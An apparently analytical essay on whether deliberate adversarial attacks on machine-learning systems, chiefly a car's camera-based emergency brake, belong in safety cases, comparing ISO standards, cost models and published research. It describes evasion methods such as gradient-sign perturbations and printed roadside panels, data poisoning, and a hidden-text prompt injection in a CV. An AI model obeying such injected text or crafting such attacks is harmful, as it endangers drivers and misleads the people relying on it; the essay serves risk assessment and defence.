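# Adversarial attacks in AI safety assurance: realistic threat or low-probability hazard?

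## What safety assurance asks about attacks on AI systems

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use. For cars, aircraft and medical devices, the developer usually makes the argument and an assessor looks for flaws in it. With machine learning, assessors also have to consider deliberate attacks, since a person can cause a model that recognises objects to fail, just as fog or a rare object can.

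An assessor might be reviewing a car's automatic emergency brake. A neural network detects vehicles and pedestrians in images from a camera behind the windscreen, and the car brakes when one is too close. The developer has tested the system at night and in heavy rain. The assessor must judge whether someone might deliberately fool the system, perhaps with a printed panel at the roadside, and whether the safety argument should address that possibility.

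### Hazards, threats and risk

A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm, whatever its cause. Braking hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear is a hazard, because the car behind may not stop in time. A threat is a way someone could deliberately cause a failure. Only a few of a hazard's many causes may be threats, so an assessor can list every hazard correctly and still miss the threats.

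A safety case is the developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An assessor makes an exclusion by agreeing to leave a threat out of the detailed analysis and recording the reasons.

Whether an exclusion is defensible depends on risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines risk in its road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The target is the absence of "unreasonable" risk, meaning risk that a society finds morally unacceptable in the context, so some risk can remain. For needless braking, the severity is that of a rear-end collision at motorway speed, whether a worn sign or a malicious one confused the camera, but the probability differs. A developer can drive enough miles to learn how often cars meet worn signs, but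 past mileage is poor evidence of whether someone will decide to tamper with a sign next year.

Security engineers measure risk differently. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines risk in terms of impact and attack feasibility (how easy an attack is to carry out), without reference to probability. A safety engineer and a security engineer can therefore both rate the same roadside panel "low risk" and mean different things.

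### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail by choosing or altering its inputs or training data. The attacker needs an input channel, meaning any route by which data reaches the model, such as a camera, a car's internal data bus, an email inbox or a training set.

In an evasion attack, the attacker gives a running system an input made to produce a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces published work on these attacks back to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple classifiers by changing the emails.

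A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker plants data in the training set to change how the trained model behaves. Suppose a developer collects photographs of road signs from a public website, and an attacker has uploaded a few hundred photographs of stop signs with yellow stickers on them, labelled "speed limit". The trained model may read ordinary stop signs correctly and fail only on those with a yellow sticker.

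Prompt injection is text placed in material that a language model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a CV, in white type that the recruiter won't see, telling the model that screens applications to rank this one first.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals and can run an exact copy. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker has almost none, though he may be able to send the system inputs and see its outputs. Keeping the model secret may not prevent an attack, because Serban and colleagues report that an input that fools one model often fools another, even one of a quite different mathematical type. An attacker can therefore practise on a substitute.

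Knowledge is one entry in a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Goals matter as much, because someone who wants the network to make any mistake has an easier task than someone who needs it to report a pedestrian where there is only a lamp post. Serban and colleagues warn that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may have nothing to do with real ones. Whether the assumptions are realistic depends on the application, so assessors cannot judge this by studying the network alone.

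### The formal definition of an adversarial example

Much of the research on evasion deals with a narrower object, the adversarial example. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define it by comparing a network with a human. Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to an input x, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and H(x) for the label that a person would give. Start from an ordinary input on which they agree, so that f(x) = H(x). A changed input x̂ is an adversarial example if all of the following hold:

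- H(x̂) = H(x), so the person's label has not changed;
- ‖x̂ − x‖ₚ ≤ d, so the change stays within a distance limit d;
- f(x̂) ≠ f(x), so the network's label has changed.

The subscript p specifies the distance measure. With p = 0, the distance is the number of pixels that differ. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single pixel.

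The choice of p matters a good deal. Suppose a greyscale photograph has 100 by 100 pixels, each with a value between 0 for black and 1 for white. If every pixel shifts by 0.01, hardly anyone would notice. The distance is 0.01 with p = ∞, 1 with p = 2, and 10,000 with p = 0. If a white sticker instead covers a black patch of 10 by 10 pixels, the distances are 1, 10 and 100 respectively. The sticker is therefore a far bigger change than the shift with p = ∞ or p = 2, but a far smaller one with p = 0.

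This affects how an assessor should read test results. A robust model is trained or built so that adversarial inputs are less likely to change its output. Developers often support a claim of robustness by checking local robustness, which means that every input within distance d of x gets the same label as x. A developer who proves this for d = 0.01 with p = ∞ has shown that an enormous number of faint changes to that photograph will not change its label, but the proof does not cover the sticker.

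Real attackers have no reason to stay inside the limit. Researchers use d largely as a stand-in for the person in the definition. In one of their traffic-light examples, Huang and colleagues approximate the human judge by assuming that two images a very small distance apart are the same, which spares them from showing every altered image to a volunteer. An attacker with a printed panel needs to meet only the last condition, a wrong label at the right moment. He can rotate a sign or shift it sideways, which changes many pixel values but still lets any driver read the sign correctly. He may not even need the human label to stay the same, if passers-by take the panel for an advertisement and nobody removes it. His constraints are physical, such as viewing angle, daylight and the chance that someone notices, and d doesn't measure them.

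The definition is also too wide because it does not require an attacker. Huang and colleagues keep the word "adversarial" for historical reasons and point out that an adversary doesn't have to be involved. In one of their examples, a driving controller steers left instead of right after researchers add rain to the image. So when a tester reports adversarial examples in a braking system, the assessor learns that the network and a human disagree on some nearby inputs. The assessor needs separate evidence to judge whether anyone will go looking for those inputs.

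### How safety and security came to be divided

Carmakers split the causes of dangerous behaviour between standards, largely because the standards were developed for different problems. The oldest is ISO 26262, on functional safety, which ISO adapted from a general standard for electrical and electronic systems. Its 2018 edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, such as when a memory chip fails or a programmer's error sends the wrong value to the brakes. ISO listed "references to cyber security" among the main changes in that edition, but did not extend the scope beyond malfunctions.

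According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), ISO's revision of that standard between 2016 and 2018 showed that an approach dealing only with failures needed a complement. A camera with no hardware faults or software bugs can still mistake a road sign for a car. A working group took on this problem, called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO issued a first specification in 2019 and the full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits in performance, and ISO singles out systems that use machine learning as a case where these matter.

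The scope of ISO 21448 excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cybersecurity threats, and feature abuse, which means deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The standard covers foreseeable misuse, but its definition of misuse leaves out any use intended to cause harm. For attacks, it refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 cybersecurity standard. ISO/SAE 21434 sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning, and explicitly accounts for attackers.

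On paper the division is tidy, and for most causes it works. Here is the same event, a car that brakes hard for nothing, with four different causes:

| Why the car brakes | Where the cause belongs |
|---|---|
| A hardware fault corrupts the distance estimate | ISO 26262 |
| The network mistakes a faded road sign for a vehicle | ISO 21448 |
| An intruder on the car's internal network sends a false braking command | ISO/SAE 21434 |
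| Someone fixes a panel to a road sign, knowing that the network will take it for a vehicle | Unclear |

In the last row, nothing has malfunctioned. The camera accurately captures what is in front of it, and the network processes the image using the parameters it learned in training, so ISO 26262 does not apply.

ISO 21448 comes very close to covering adversarial attacks. Its definition of a triggering condition, the circumstance that sets off a dangerous reaction, does not mention intent. The standard's example is an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign on a highway for the vehicle ahead. ISO's overview of hazard causes also puts the effects of "passive infrastructure", which would seem to include road signs, within scope. But the scope statement excludes cybersecurity threats, so the standard covers a network's weakness but not someone's deliberate exploitation of it.

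The security standard could cover this case. ISO/SAE define a weakness as a "defect or characteristic" that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a network's tendency to misread certain panels is surely a characteristic. But their examples are things like design flaws, software defects and outdated cryptography. The standard's threat scenarios compromise a property such as the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an asset, and it takes an argument to show that a panel does this when the attacker has touched nothing in the car. The standard also prescribes no specific technology or solution, so its scope statement does not call for testing a camera network against printed panels.

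With some effort, a reader can interpret ISO/SAE 21434 as covering the panel, and the standard notes that security engineers can coordinate with other disciplines. But a safety team can still exclude the attack because it is deliberate, while the security team overlooks it because nobody broke into anything. Both teams would be reading their own standards reasonably. On the safety side, for example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) leaves security out of its safety case for a pedestrian braking system because SOTIF excludes hostile attacks.

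Some researchers have worked across the boundary between safety and cybersecurity. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) applies the SOTIF process to compromised sensors because, from inside the system, an attack on a sensor can look like a performance limit. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) acknowledges that such research usually counts as cybersecurity, but argues that malicious signs and obstacles are part of the environment in which automated cars operate. The boundary may change, since ISO's catalogue lists ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as "to be revised". For now, the assessor of the emergency brake has to decide with little help from the scope statements.

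### Two answers

Researchers disagree about how much adversarial examples matter. Serban and colleagues found that researchers claim consequences for security in many publications, while others call such claims exaggerated and want clear security requirements first. Assessors face the same disagreement in practice.

One answer is that a deliberate attack is a low-probability hazard, because getting crafted data into the system would take extreme effort. The assessor records this reason for excluding attacks and spends the time on glare, fog and worn signs, which cars encounter every day. The other answer is that an attack is a realistic threat that deserves detailed analysis, because an attacker looks for an input that the model gets wrong, however rare, and puts it where the system will receive it. On some input channels, this takes very little effort.

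## The case for treating attacks as a low-probability hazard

An assessor can defend excluding deliberate attacks with either of two arguments. The first is that an outsider would need extreme effort to get a crafted input into the system, so it will almost never happen. The second is that a robust model would cost its owner more than the attacks would. An assessor who rejects the first argument can still use the second, because it allows for some attacks getting through.

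### The argument from access

Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Adversarial inputs do not arise by chance, because ordinary operation practically never produces one.
2. A model will therefore receive one only if somebody makes it and delivers it.
3. The input channel is closed, so an outsider would first have to break into the system.
4. Breaking in, and then making an input that works, takes extreme effort.
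5. Hardly anyone makes an extreme effort of this kind, so the likelihood of an attack is negligible.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a thesis on how regulators might certify neural networks for aircraft and similar uses, sets out the mathematical basis for the claim about chance. Developers train a network f to minimise its average error, E[L(f(x), y)], where L measures how far the output f(x) is from the right answer y. They average over examples that they assume are drawn independently from a single distribution. An adversarial example violates this assumption because somebody has searched for it.

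The fast gradient sign method, one of the white-box methods Valentin lists, shows how much searching an attack involves. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether making it lighter or darker would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. For a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, that means 10,000 coordinated choices. Random noise of the same size would shift about half the pixels in the wrong direction, so the effects would mostly cancel. If every pixel matters equally and the effects add up, the coordinated shifts have 10,000 times the effect of one pixel, while random shifts typically have about 100 times. Valentin concludes that if real images fit the training assumption, adversarial examples are at most minimally likely to occur naturally, and that nobody needs to defend against them where there is no adversary.

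That condition may not hold, since roads change after the developer has finished collecting data. Rain can also mislead a network without any attacker, as in Huang and colleagues' driving example. But a defender of the exclusion can accept both points, because the ordinary safety analysis under ISO 21448 should cover rain, glare and new kinds of vehicle whether or not attackers exist. The inputs that remain after that analysis are the finely tuned ones, which do need a person to create them.

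The claim that the channel is closed has support from industry. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues are engineers at Bosch, which supplies driver-assistance systems. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), they note that most research on adversarial examples lets the attacker change pixel values directly. In a car, the attacker would need access to the pixel buffer, the memory that holds the camera's image before the network reads it. Willers and colleagues say this kind of attack doesn't scale well, presumably because the attacker has to get into vehicles one at a time, and they call it "probably a neglectable threat model".

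If they are right, the assessor of the emergency brake can set aside much of the published research. A paper may report that faint changes to every pixel make a detector miss pedestrians, but an attacker could make those changes to the brake's input only from inside the car's electronics. An attacker with that access has better options than altering pixels. Valentin argues that certification of any kind becomes nearly impossible once attackers can reach the hardware, because they could swap components, modify the code or damage the machine. A more robust network wouldn't stop them, so the problem belongs to ordinary vehicle security.

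The attacker also has to fool a whole system, while most experiments test a network alone. Willers and colleagues point out that missing an object in a single frame may not matter, because object tracking can fill the gap and a plausibility check can reject a pedestrian's disappearance within milliseconds. The error becomes serious when it lasts for several consecutive frames. Data from other sensors may also conflict with the camera's. Valentin cites researchers who doubt, for such reasons, that attacks matter much to a moving car, but he also cites successful attacks on video.

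### Access to the output

Access can also mean being able to see how the model responds to an input. Network intrusion detection systems monitor a network's traffic and alert its managers to suspected break-ins. An intruder's traffic passes through the detector by design, but elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) base their case in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* on the intruder's inability to see the output. Many black-box attacks work by trial and error, in which the attacker submits variants of an input and watches how the model's confidence or decision changes. An outsider can't do this with an intrusion detector, because the alerts go to the network's managers.

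The attacker can still alter his traffic blindly, which elShehaby and Matrawy say gives inconsistent results, or practise on a substitute model trained on similar data. In either case he has to change actual network traffic. The detector uses features calculated from that traffic, such as the length of the longest packet, so he has to find packet changes that shift those features in the right way. The altered traffic must also still achieve its malicious purpose. The detector may change in the meantime, and elShehaby and Matrawy found in their experiments that continuous retraining can make attacks less effective, even when the training includes no examples of attacks.

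Later in the year, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) called white-box access to such a detector "highly unrealistic" in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, though they assumed it in their tests to give the attacker every advantage. Both papers are drafts by the same two researchers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. In the earlier paper, they accept that attacks can compromise intrusion detectors, and they class attacks that need no queries as the most practical kind.

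Their reasoning also doesn't apply well to the emergency brake, because anyone can buy the car, put a panel in front of it on private land and see whether it brakes, whereas an outsider can't see a company's intrusion alerts.

### How far the access argument reaches

The argument is strongest when the developer can show who controls all of the model's inputs. Valentin's main example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. The camera is part of the aircraft and the runway is inside an airport fence, so a stranger would struggle to reach either. The argument is weaker for the emergency brake because its camera, though equally well protected, faces a public road that strangers can reach.

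Valentin tells developers to close the channel by hiding the model's parameters and architecture, restricting access to the training data where necessary, and keeping people away from the sensor and the computer. Where developers can't keep outsiders away from the model and its data, he considers attacks a substantial risk in safety-critical applications, with potentially catastrophic consequences. His table of countermeasures lists none for an attacker who can run the model and alter objects in the world, and marks an attack in that case as "feasible". The owner of a car with the emergency brake has much the same access.

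Willers and colleagues also dismiss only changes to the pixel buffer. Physical attacks, they say, do scale well, because an attacker can put stickers on objects or partly cover the sensor without hacking into any vehicle. They think developers can't assume any threat model by default and must argue for their choice case by case. An assessor can therefore cite them to exclude pixel tampering from the analysis of the brake, but not the roadside panel.

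The safety case for SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, follows ISO 21448 in leaving attacks out, but it doesn't use the access argument. Borg and colleagues worked through AMLAS, a University of York process that produces 34 items of safety evidence, and found that even a simulated system for very limited driving conditions needed a large safety case. They mention attacks in only one sentence, about scope, and don't suggest that attacks are unlikely. A developer can cite SMIRK as a precedent for handling attacks outside the safety case, but should be able to say where they are handled.

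### The argument from cost

Even if the channel is open and some attacks will come, training a robust model may help less than it seems to, partly because proofs of robustness cover so few inputs. Valentin considers inputs made up of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a proof that the output is safe as long as no number changes by more than 0.1. The proof covers at most a fraction 0.2ᵈ of all possible inputs, which is about one ten-millionth when d is ten. He concedes that real images occupy a tiny part of that space, so the share of real images covered may shrink more slowly as d grows.

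The computation required is another obstacle to formal verification. In a 2021 competition for verification tools, one image benchmark used 32-by-32-pixel pictures and allowed each value to change by up to 1/255. Its network was ten to a thousand times smaller than those in common use. Valentin concluded in 2022 that most vision tasks were beyond formal certification, and advised regulators not to require formal defences yet.

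Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and argue that most companies would lose money on a robust model. Such models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs because they do not use weak statistical clues that are helpful but easy to exploit. They also cost more to train. Using figures from 2018 and 2019, Raff and colleagues put the cost of training a conventional model at between $40 and $100,000, and say that a robust one can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. For a safety assessor, the loss of accuracy is the more serious objection. If the robust version of the brake misses a few more pedestrians, it will do so in everyday driving, even without an attack.

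Raff and colleagues turn this into a break-even calculation. They use five quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the ordinary model.
- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up, so its accuracy is A − z.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The robust model handles an attacked input like any other, so it gets that input wrong with probability 1 − A + z. The expected costs per input are:

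- ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
- robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Subtracting the second from the first shows what the developer gets for the money. The robust model saves cₐp(A − z) on attacks and loses cₙ(1 − p)z on everything else. The two amounts are equal when

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = Ap. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, z is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The robust model is therefore worth choosing only if it loses at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means staying at or above 94.05%.

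An obvious objection is that errors caused by attackers cost more. Raff and colleagues raise it themselves, with the example of a model that approves loans. An honest customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. Suppose, then, that an attack error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, but that attacks make up only 0.01% of inputs. The limit becomes

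z = (100 × 0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.9999 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0094,

or 0.94 points, almost exactly as before. As long as attacks are rare, the limit depends mainly on the attack rate multiplied by the cost ratio, so a hundredfold increase in one offsets a hundredfold fall in the other. But if errors cost 100 times as much and attacks stay at 1%, the robust model can lose nearly 48 points and still be worth having. High stakes alone therefore don't defeat the cost argument, provided that attacks are rare enough.

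### The price of training

The calculation so far leaves out the extra cost of training the robust model. Call it D, spread over all the inputs that the model will process. A robust model is then worthwhile only if

cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z + D.

If all errors cost the same, an error must cost more than D / (Ap − z). Raff and colleagues give the same result, although their printed equation mistakenly has a minus sign instead of a plus before the robust model's attack term. Their result follows from the corrected equation.

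Suppose that robust training costs an extra $1 million and that the model will process 100 million inputs, so that D is one cent. If the ordinary model's accuracy is still 95%, the attack rate is still 1%, and the robust model is half a point less accurate, robust training is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 0.01 / (0.0095 − 0.005), or about $2.22. If the robust model loses 0.95 points or more, robust training isn't worthwhile however much an error costs, because the robust model makes at least as many errors as the ordinary one. A spam filter might well fall below the $2.22 threshold, since a missed advertisement wastes only a few seconds of its reader's time. For a system whose errors can cause collisions, the cost of training hardly matters, and the choice depends on how much accuracy the robust model loses.

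The premium may not always exist either. In *No-Defense Defense*, elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations of intrusion detectors and found that networks with fewer layers and fewer input features were generally harder to attack. On ordinary traffic, a network with one hidden layer and 30 features was right 99.94% of the time and took about 8 seconds to train, while one with five hidden layers and all 123 features reached 99.98% and took 37 seconds, so z is 0.04 points and D is negative. If the small network resisted every attack, as the cost model assumes, it would be the better choice once attacks exceeded roughly one input in 2,500. Network traffic is much simpler than camera images, so a developer of vision systems can't count on the same result. Still, an assessor should ask for the actual accuracy loss before accepting that robustness sacrifices too much.

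### Which attacks the cost argument dismisses

Raff and colleagues then apply the model to nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge. Besides poisoning and evasion, they include inversion, in which the attacker extracts information about the model or its training data. They rate the combinations as follows:

| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
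| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Impractical" attacks require so much information that the cost is unreasonable. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the owner is negligent. Whether poisoning gets this rating depends on how well the owner controls the training data. "Solvable" attacks have good countermeasures that don't require a robust model. "Realistic" attacks have a reasonable chance of success, and Raff and colleagues say a robust model would be an important defence against them.

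One of the most sceptical papers on the subject rates evasion as realistic when the attacker has only partial knowledge of the model, or almost none. The roadside panel belongs to this category. The ratings come from the writers' judgement of each scenario, not from measured attack rates. In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris published a revised version under the same title, which keeps the table. An assessor always has a specific use to consider, but the revision adds that the ratings describe the average company and not any specific actor or use.

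Raff and colleagues call white-box attacks impractical because few outsiders know everything about a company's model. But in the cases they review, they find robust methods most useful after a data theft, or when customers receive the model as part of a product and can reverse-engineer it. A car with an on-board vision network is such a product, so a determined buyer might learn everything about the model without breaking into the manufacturer's systems.

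For grey-box attacks, they cite a 2021 study that Raff co-wrote with Richards and colleagues, in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. The lower success rate strengthens the cost argument, because the break-even calculation assumed that every attack succeeds. If an attacked input fools the ordinary model with probability s, the limit with equal costs becomes z = p(s − (1 − A)). With s at one third and the other values as before, the robust model can lose only 0.28 points.

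But 33% is the success rate per attempt. An attacker who makes five independent attempts at that rate has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts are seldom independent and each one may expose the attacker. It depends on whether the system allows repeated attempts.

### Easier ways to do the same harm

Raff and colleagues also ask why anyone would choose an adversarial attack. Their main example is a hospital that uses a model to read scans. An attacker could alter a scan so that the model reports cancer in a healthy patient, but would have to get into the hospital's systems, change the image and avoid detection. Changing the patient's medical record would take much less effort and have the same result. Similarly, someone who wants to get malicious software past a virus scanner can disguise its contents with a ready-made packing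 tool, without using machine learning.

The same reasoning applies to the brake. Someone who wants cars to stop suddenly on a motorway could drop an object from a bridge, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. Making the network more robust would not protect drivers from that. On this view, the assessor should compare the panel with all the other ways of causing the same crash, among which it will rank low.

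The availability of cruder methods is a good reason to doubt that attackers will bother with elaborate ones, but only if the cruder methods serve them equally well. A person attacking cars from a bridge can be seen, and the danger ends when the road is cleared. A panel that passes for an advertisement might stay up for weeks and affect every car with the same network. For an attacker who wants to remain anonymous or discredit a particular manufacturer, the bridge attack is not a substitute for the panel. The comparison also depends on how hard the panel is to make, so an assessor can't settle it just by naming a cruder crime.

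### Attackers who respond to weakness

The main weakness of the cost model is that it treats p as fixed. Unlike faded signs, attacks can become more common because a model is vulnerable to them, since attackers choose targets where they expect to succeed and benefit. Suppose that fraudsters account for 0.01% of applications to the loan model. With equal error costs and 95% accuracy, a robust model is worth using only if it loses less than about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Then someone finds a way of filling in the form that the model always approves, and shares it. If attacks rise to 5% of applications, the limit rises to 4.75 points, even though neither model has changed.

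The break-even formula still works if p is the attack rate that the ordinary model will face once people know its weakness. Today's rate may be too low, because nobody may have looked for the weakness yet. The robust model's attack rate doesn't matter, because with equal error costs its expected cost per input is the cost of an error multiplied by 1 − A + z, which doesn't contain p.

Defenders of the low-probability view can fairly reply that attackers who respond to incentives also stay away when other crimes pay better. Raff and colleagues use this to explain why hospitals don't yet seem to suffer from adversarial attacks. Criminals who target hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks the victim's files until someone pays, and fooling a model would earn them less for more work. But Raff and colleagues write that if a company improves only its standard security and its ordinary models,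 adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option, so the company should at least include robustness in its long-term plans.

Proponents of this view recommend cheaper measures that keep the attack rate, p, low or reveal when it rises. A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone submits inputs, and can retrain its model every quarter so that attackers have to start again. It can also estimate an upper limit on p by having experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they examine 3,000 random inputs and find no attacks, they can be about 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1% during that period. The company can then wait to pay for a robust model until the rate starts to rise.

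Waiting makes sense for the lender, whose losses come one loan at a time and who can change the model within weeks. It is a poor approach for the emergency brake, because a sample of last year's camera images can't include a panel that someone puts up tomorrow, and the first sign of a successful attack may be a collision.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions to their general advice for governments and their suppliers, organisations that offer attackers a high reward, and companies whose models go into other companies' products, such as a firm that sells vision networks to carmakers. They recommend that these organisations list the plausible attacks on each model, work out the circumstances in which each could happen, and only then decide where robustness is worth the cost. For the vision firm, the cost argument may justify going without a robust model, but only after this analysis.

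## The case for treating attacks as a realistic threat

The access argument starts from the fact that adversarial inputs practically never arise by chance. People who treat attacks as a realistic threat accept this but think it matters little, because an attacker doesn't rely on chance. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) write in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that adversarial examples rarely occur by accident, but that attackers can search for them efficiently. All three worked at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's federal cybersecurity agency.

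### Choosing the rare failure

Suppose one camera frame in 100 million would make the emergency brake's network detect a vehicle that isn't there. At 30 frames a second, the camera records 100 million frames in about 926 hours. If each frame is an independent draw from ordinary driving, someone who drives an hour a day would encounter such a frame about once every two and a half years.

Successive frames aren't independent, because they show nearly the same scene. If each bad scene fools the network for 30 frames in a row, the average number of bad frames stays the same, but the bad scenes are about 27,800 hours apart, or 76 years for the same driver.

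Neither figure matters to an attacker who has found one of those scenes and can print it on a panel. If he puts the panel beside a motorway, every passing car with that network is exposed to it. Let e(x) = 1 if the network gets input x wrong and e(x) = 0 if it gets it right. Road tests estimate the average of e(x) over ordinary driving, but the attacker is interested in the maximum of e(x) over A, the set of inputs he can deliver. Further training might cut the average to one in a billion, but the maximum is still 1 if A contains a single failing input, and the attacker can exploit that input if he can find it.

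A very low measured error rate doesn't rule out attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset with many dimensions on which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose measured error rate was below one in 100 million. Nobody had shown the same tight relation between error rate and vulnerability for real images, so an assessor can't assume that every camera network is this easy to attack.

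Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper and helped devise the fast gradient sign method, argues, speaking for himself, that the share of possible inputs on which a model fails is mostly irrelevant to security. He thinks it matters more whether the failures are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. For a given photograph and step size, the method produces a single altered picture. Such pictures are a tiny share of all possible pictures, yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability.

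His co-authors put more weight on the error rate. They describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. This takes about 100 attempts on average against a model with a 1% error rate, but would take 100 million against the network in the example, so a low error rate does stop an attacker who only guesses.

A defender of the access argument can reply that all the difficulty lies in A. A stranger may be unable to deliver any input to Valentin's runway camera, and to attack the brake he has to make a physical object that works. Berghoff and colleagues say this takes much more effort than altering a digital image, because the attacker can't foresee every viewing angle, temperature and speck of dirt on the sensor. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They report in *Security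 and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) that even attackers who know every detail of the software and the model seldom succeed at the first attempt.

Under the selection argument, the developer can't use how often an error occurs naturally as evidence about attacks, and has to examine what an attacker could put in front of the camera. The argument doesn't prove that an attack on the brake is easy.

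### When redundant channels fail together

Engineers often guard against a faulty channel by adding a second one. Suppose a car has two vision networks, each of which falsely reports a vehicle once in 10,000 inputs, and the car brakes only when both report one. If the errors are independent, both networks falsely report a vehicle once in 100 million inputs.

Now an attacker designs inputs that always fool the first network and fool the second 30% of the time. Both networks fail on 30% of these inputs, which is 30 million times the calculated rate. The probability of a joint failure is always the probability that the first network fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed. Assuming independence, the developer used 0.0001 for the second factor, but under this attack it is 0.3.

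If a share p of all inputs are attacks, the overall rate of joint failure is

(1 − p) × 10⁻⁸ + 0.3p.

Attacks add more to the failure rate than chance does once p exceeds about one input in 30 million, which is one frame in about 278 hours of driving at 30 frames a second. A developer who gives one in 100 million as the failure rate on the road is therefore also claiming that attacks are much rarer than one input in 30 million.

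Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event disables several channels at once, as when low sun dazzles two cameras. An attacker, however, may be looking for a weakness that the channels share. Such weaknesses are common, since an input that fools one network often fools another. Berghoff and colleagues cite one explanation, which is that the fragile clues lie in the training data, so networks that learn from similar photographs pick up similar weaknesses. Buying the second network from another supplier may therefore add less protection than the developer hopes.

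Berghoff and colleagues still recommend redundancy. They expect it to reduce an attack's chance of success at least slightly, and suggest using conceptually different models trained on separate samples of data. They say the further benefit of these precautions is their intuition. The 30% in the example is only an illustration, so a developer would have to measure the figure for their own system.

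Using different kinds of sensors should help more, because a printed panel that looks like a car to a camera is unlikely to return a car's echo to a radar. Evtimov and colleagues note that objects can also fool depth-sensing systems, but that such objects are more conspicuous and harder to make.

The benefit also depends on how the car combines its channels. If it brakes only when camera and radar agree, an attacker can make it miss a pedestrian by fooling just one. If either can trigger the brakes, fooling one is enough to cause needless braking. With three channels and a majority vote, either attack requires fooling two. But the combining logic may itself be weak. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models, and that improving each model's accuracy did not remove them.

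### Crude attacks

Attackers can fool some systems without specialist techniques such as the fast gradient sign method, which requires thousands of coordinated pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make an unnoticeable change, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can get past a copyright detector by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Someone whose face is on a list of banned visitors needs a disguise that the guards won't find suspicious, but he doesn't have to look like himself.

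A defence against faint changes may do nothing against a real attacker, who is free to make larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits. Its defence had withstood many attacks that changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they ignored that limit but altered only the background, the digits stayed easy to read and the network's accuracy fell to zero. In a second test, they drew a line across each image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network's internals. It took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

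Evtimov and colleagues similarly concluded from deployed systems that unsophisticated attacks are currently more probable than finely tuned ones and just as hard to defend against. One reason is that the standard image collections label printed or projected objects the same way as real ones, so a detector trained on them will mistake a life-size photograph of a pedestrian for a real pedestrian. This attack requires a large printer but no knowledge of machine learning.

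Sceptics can cite Gilmer and colleagues too. Their best-known example is the stop sign. Many researchers have altered stop signs with carefully designed stickers, but knocking the sign over is easier, works every time and already happens. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down, so a developer who deals with signs lost to the wind has also dealt with signs knocked over by vandals.

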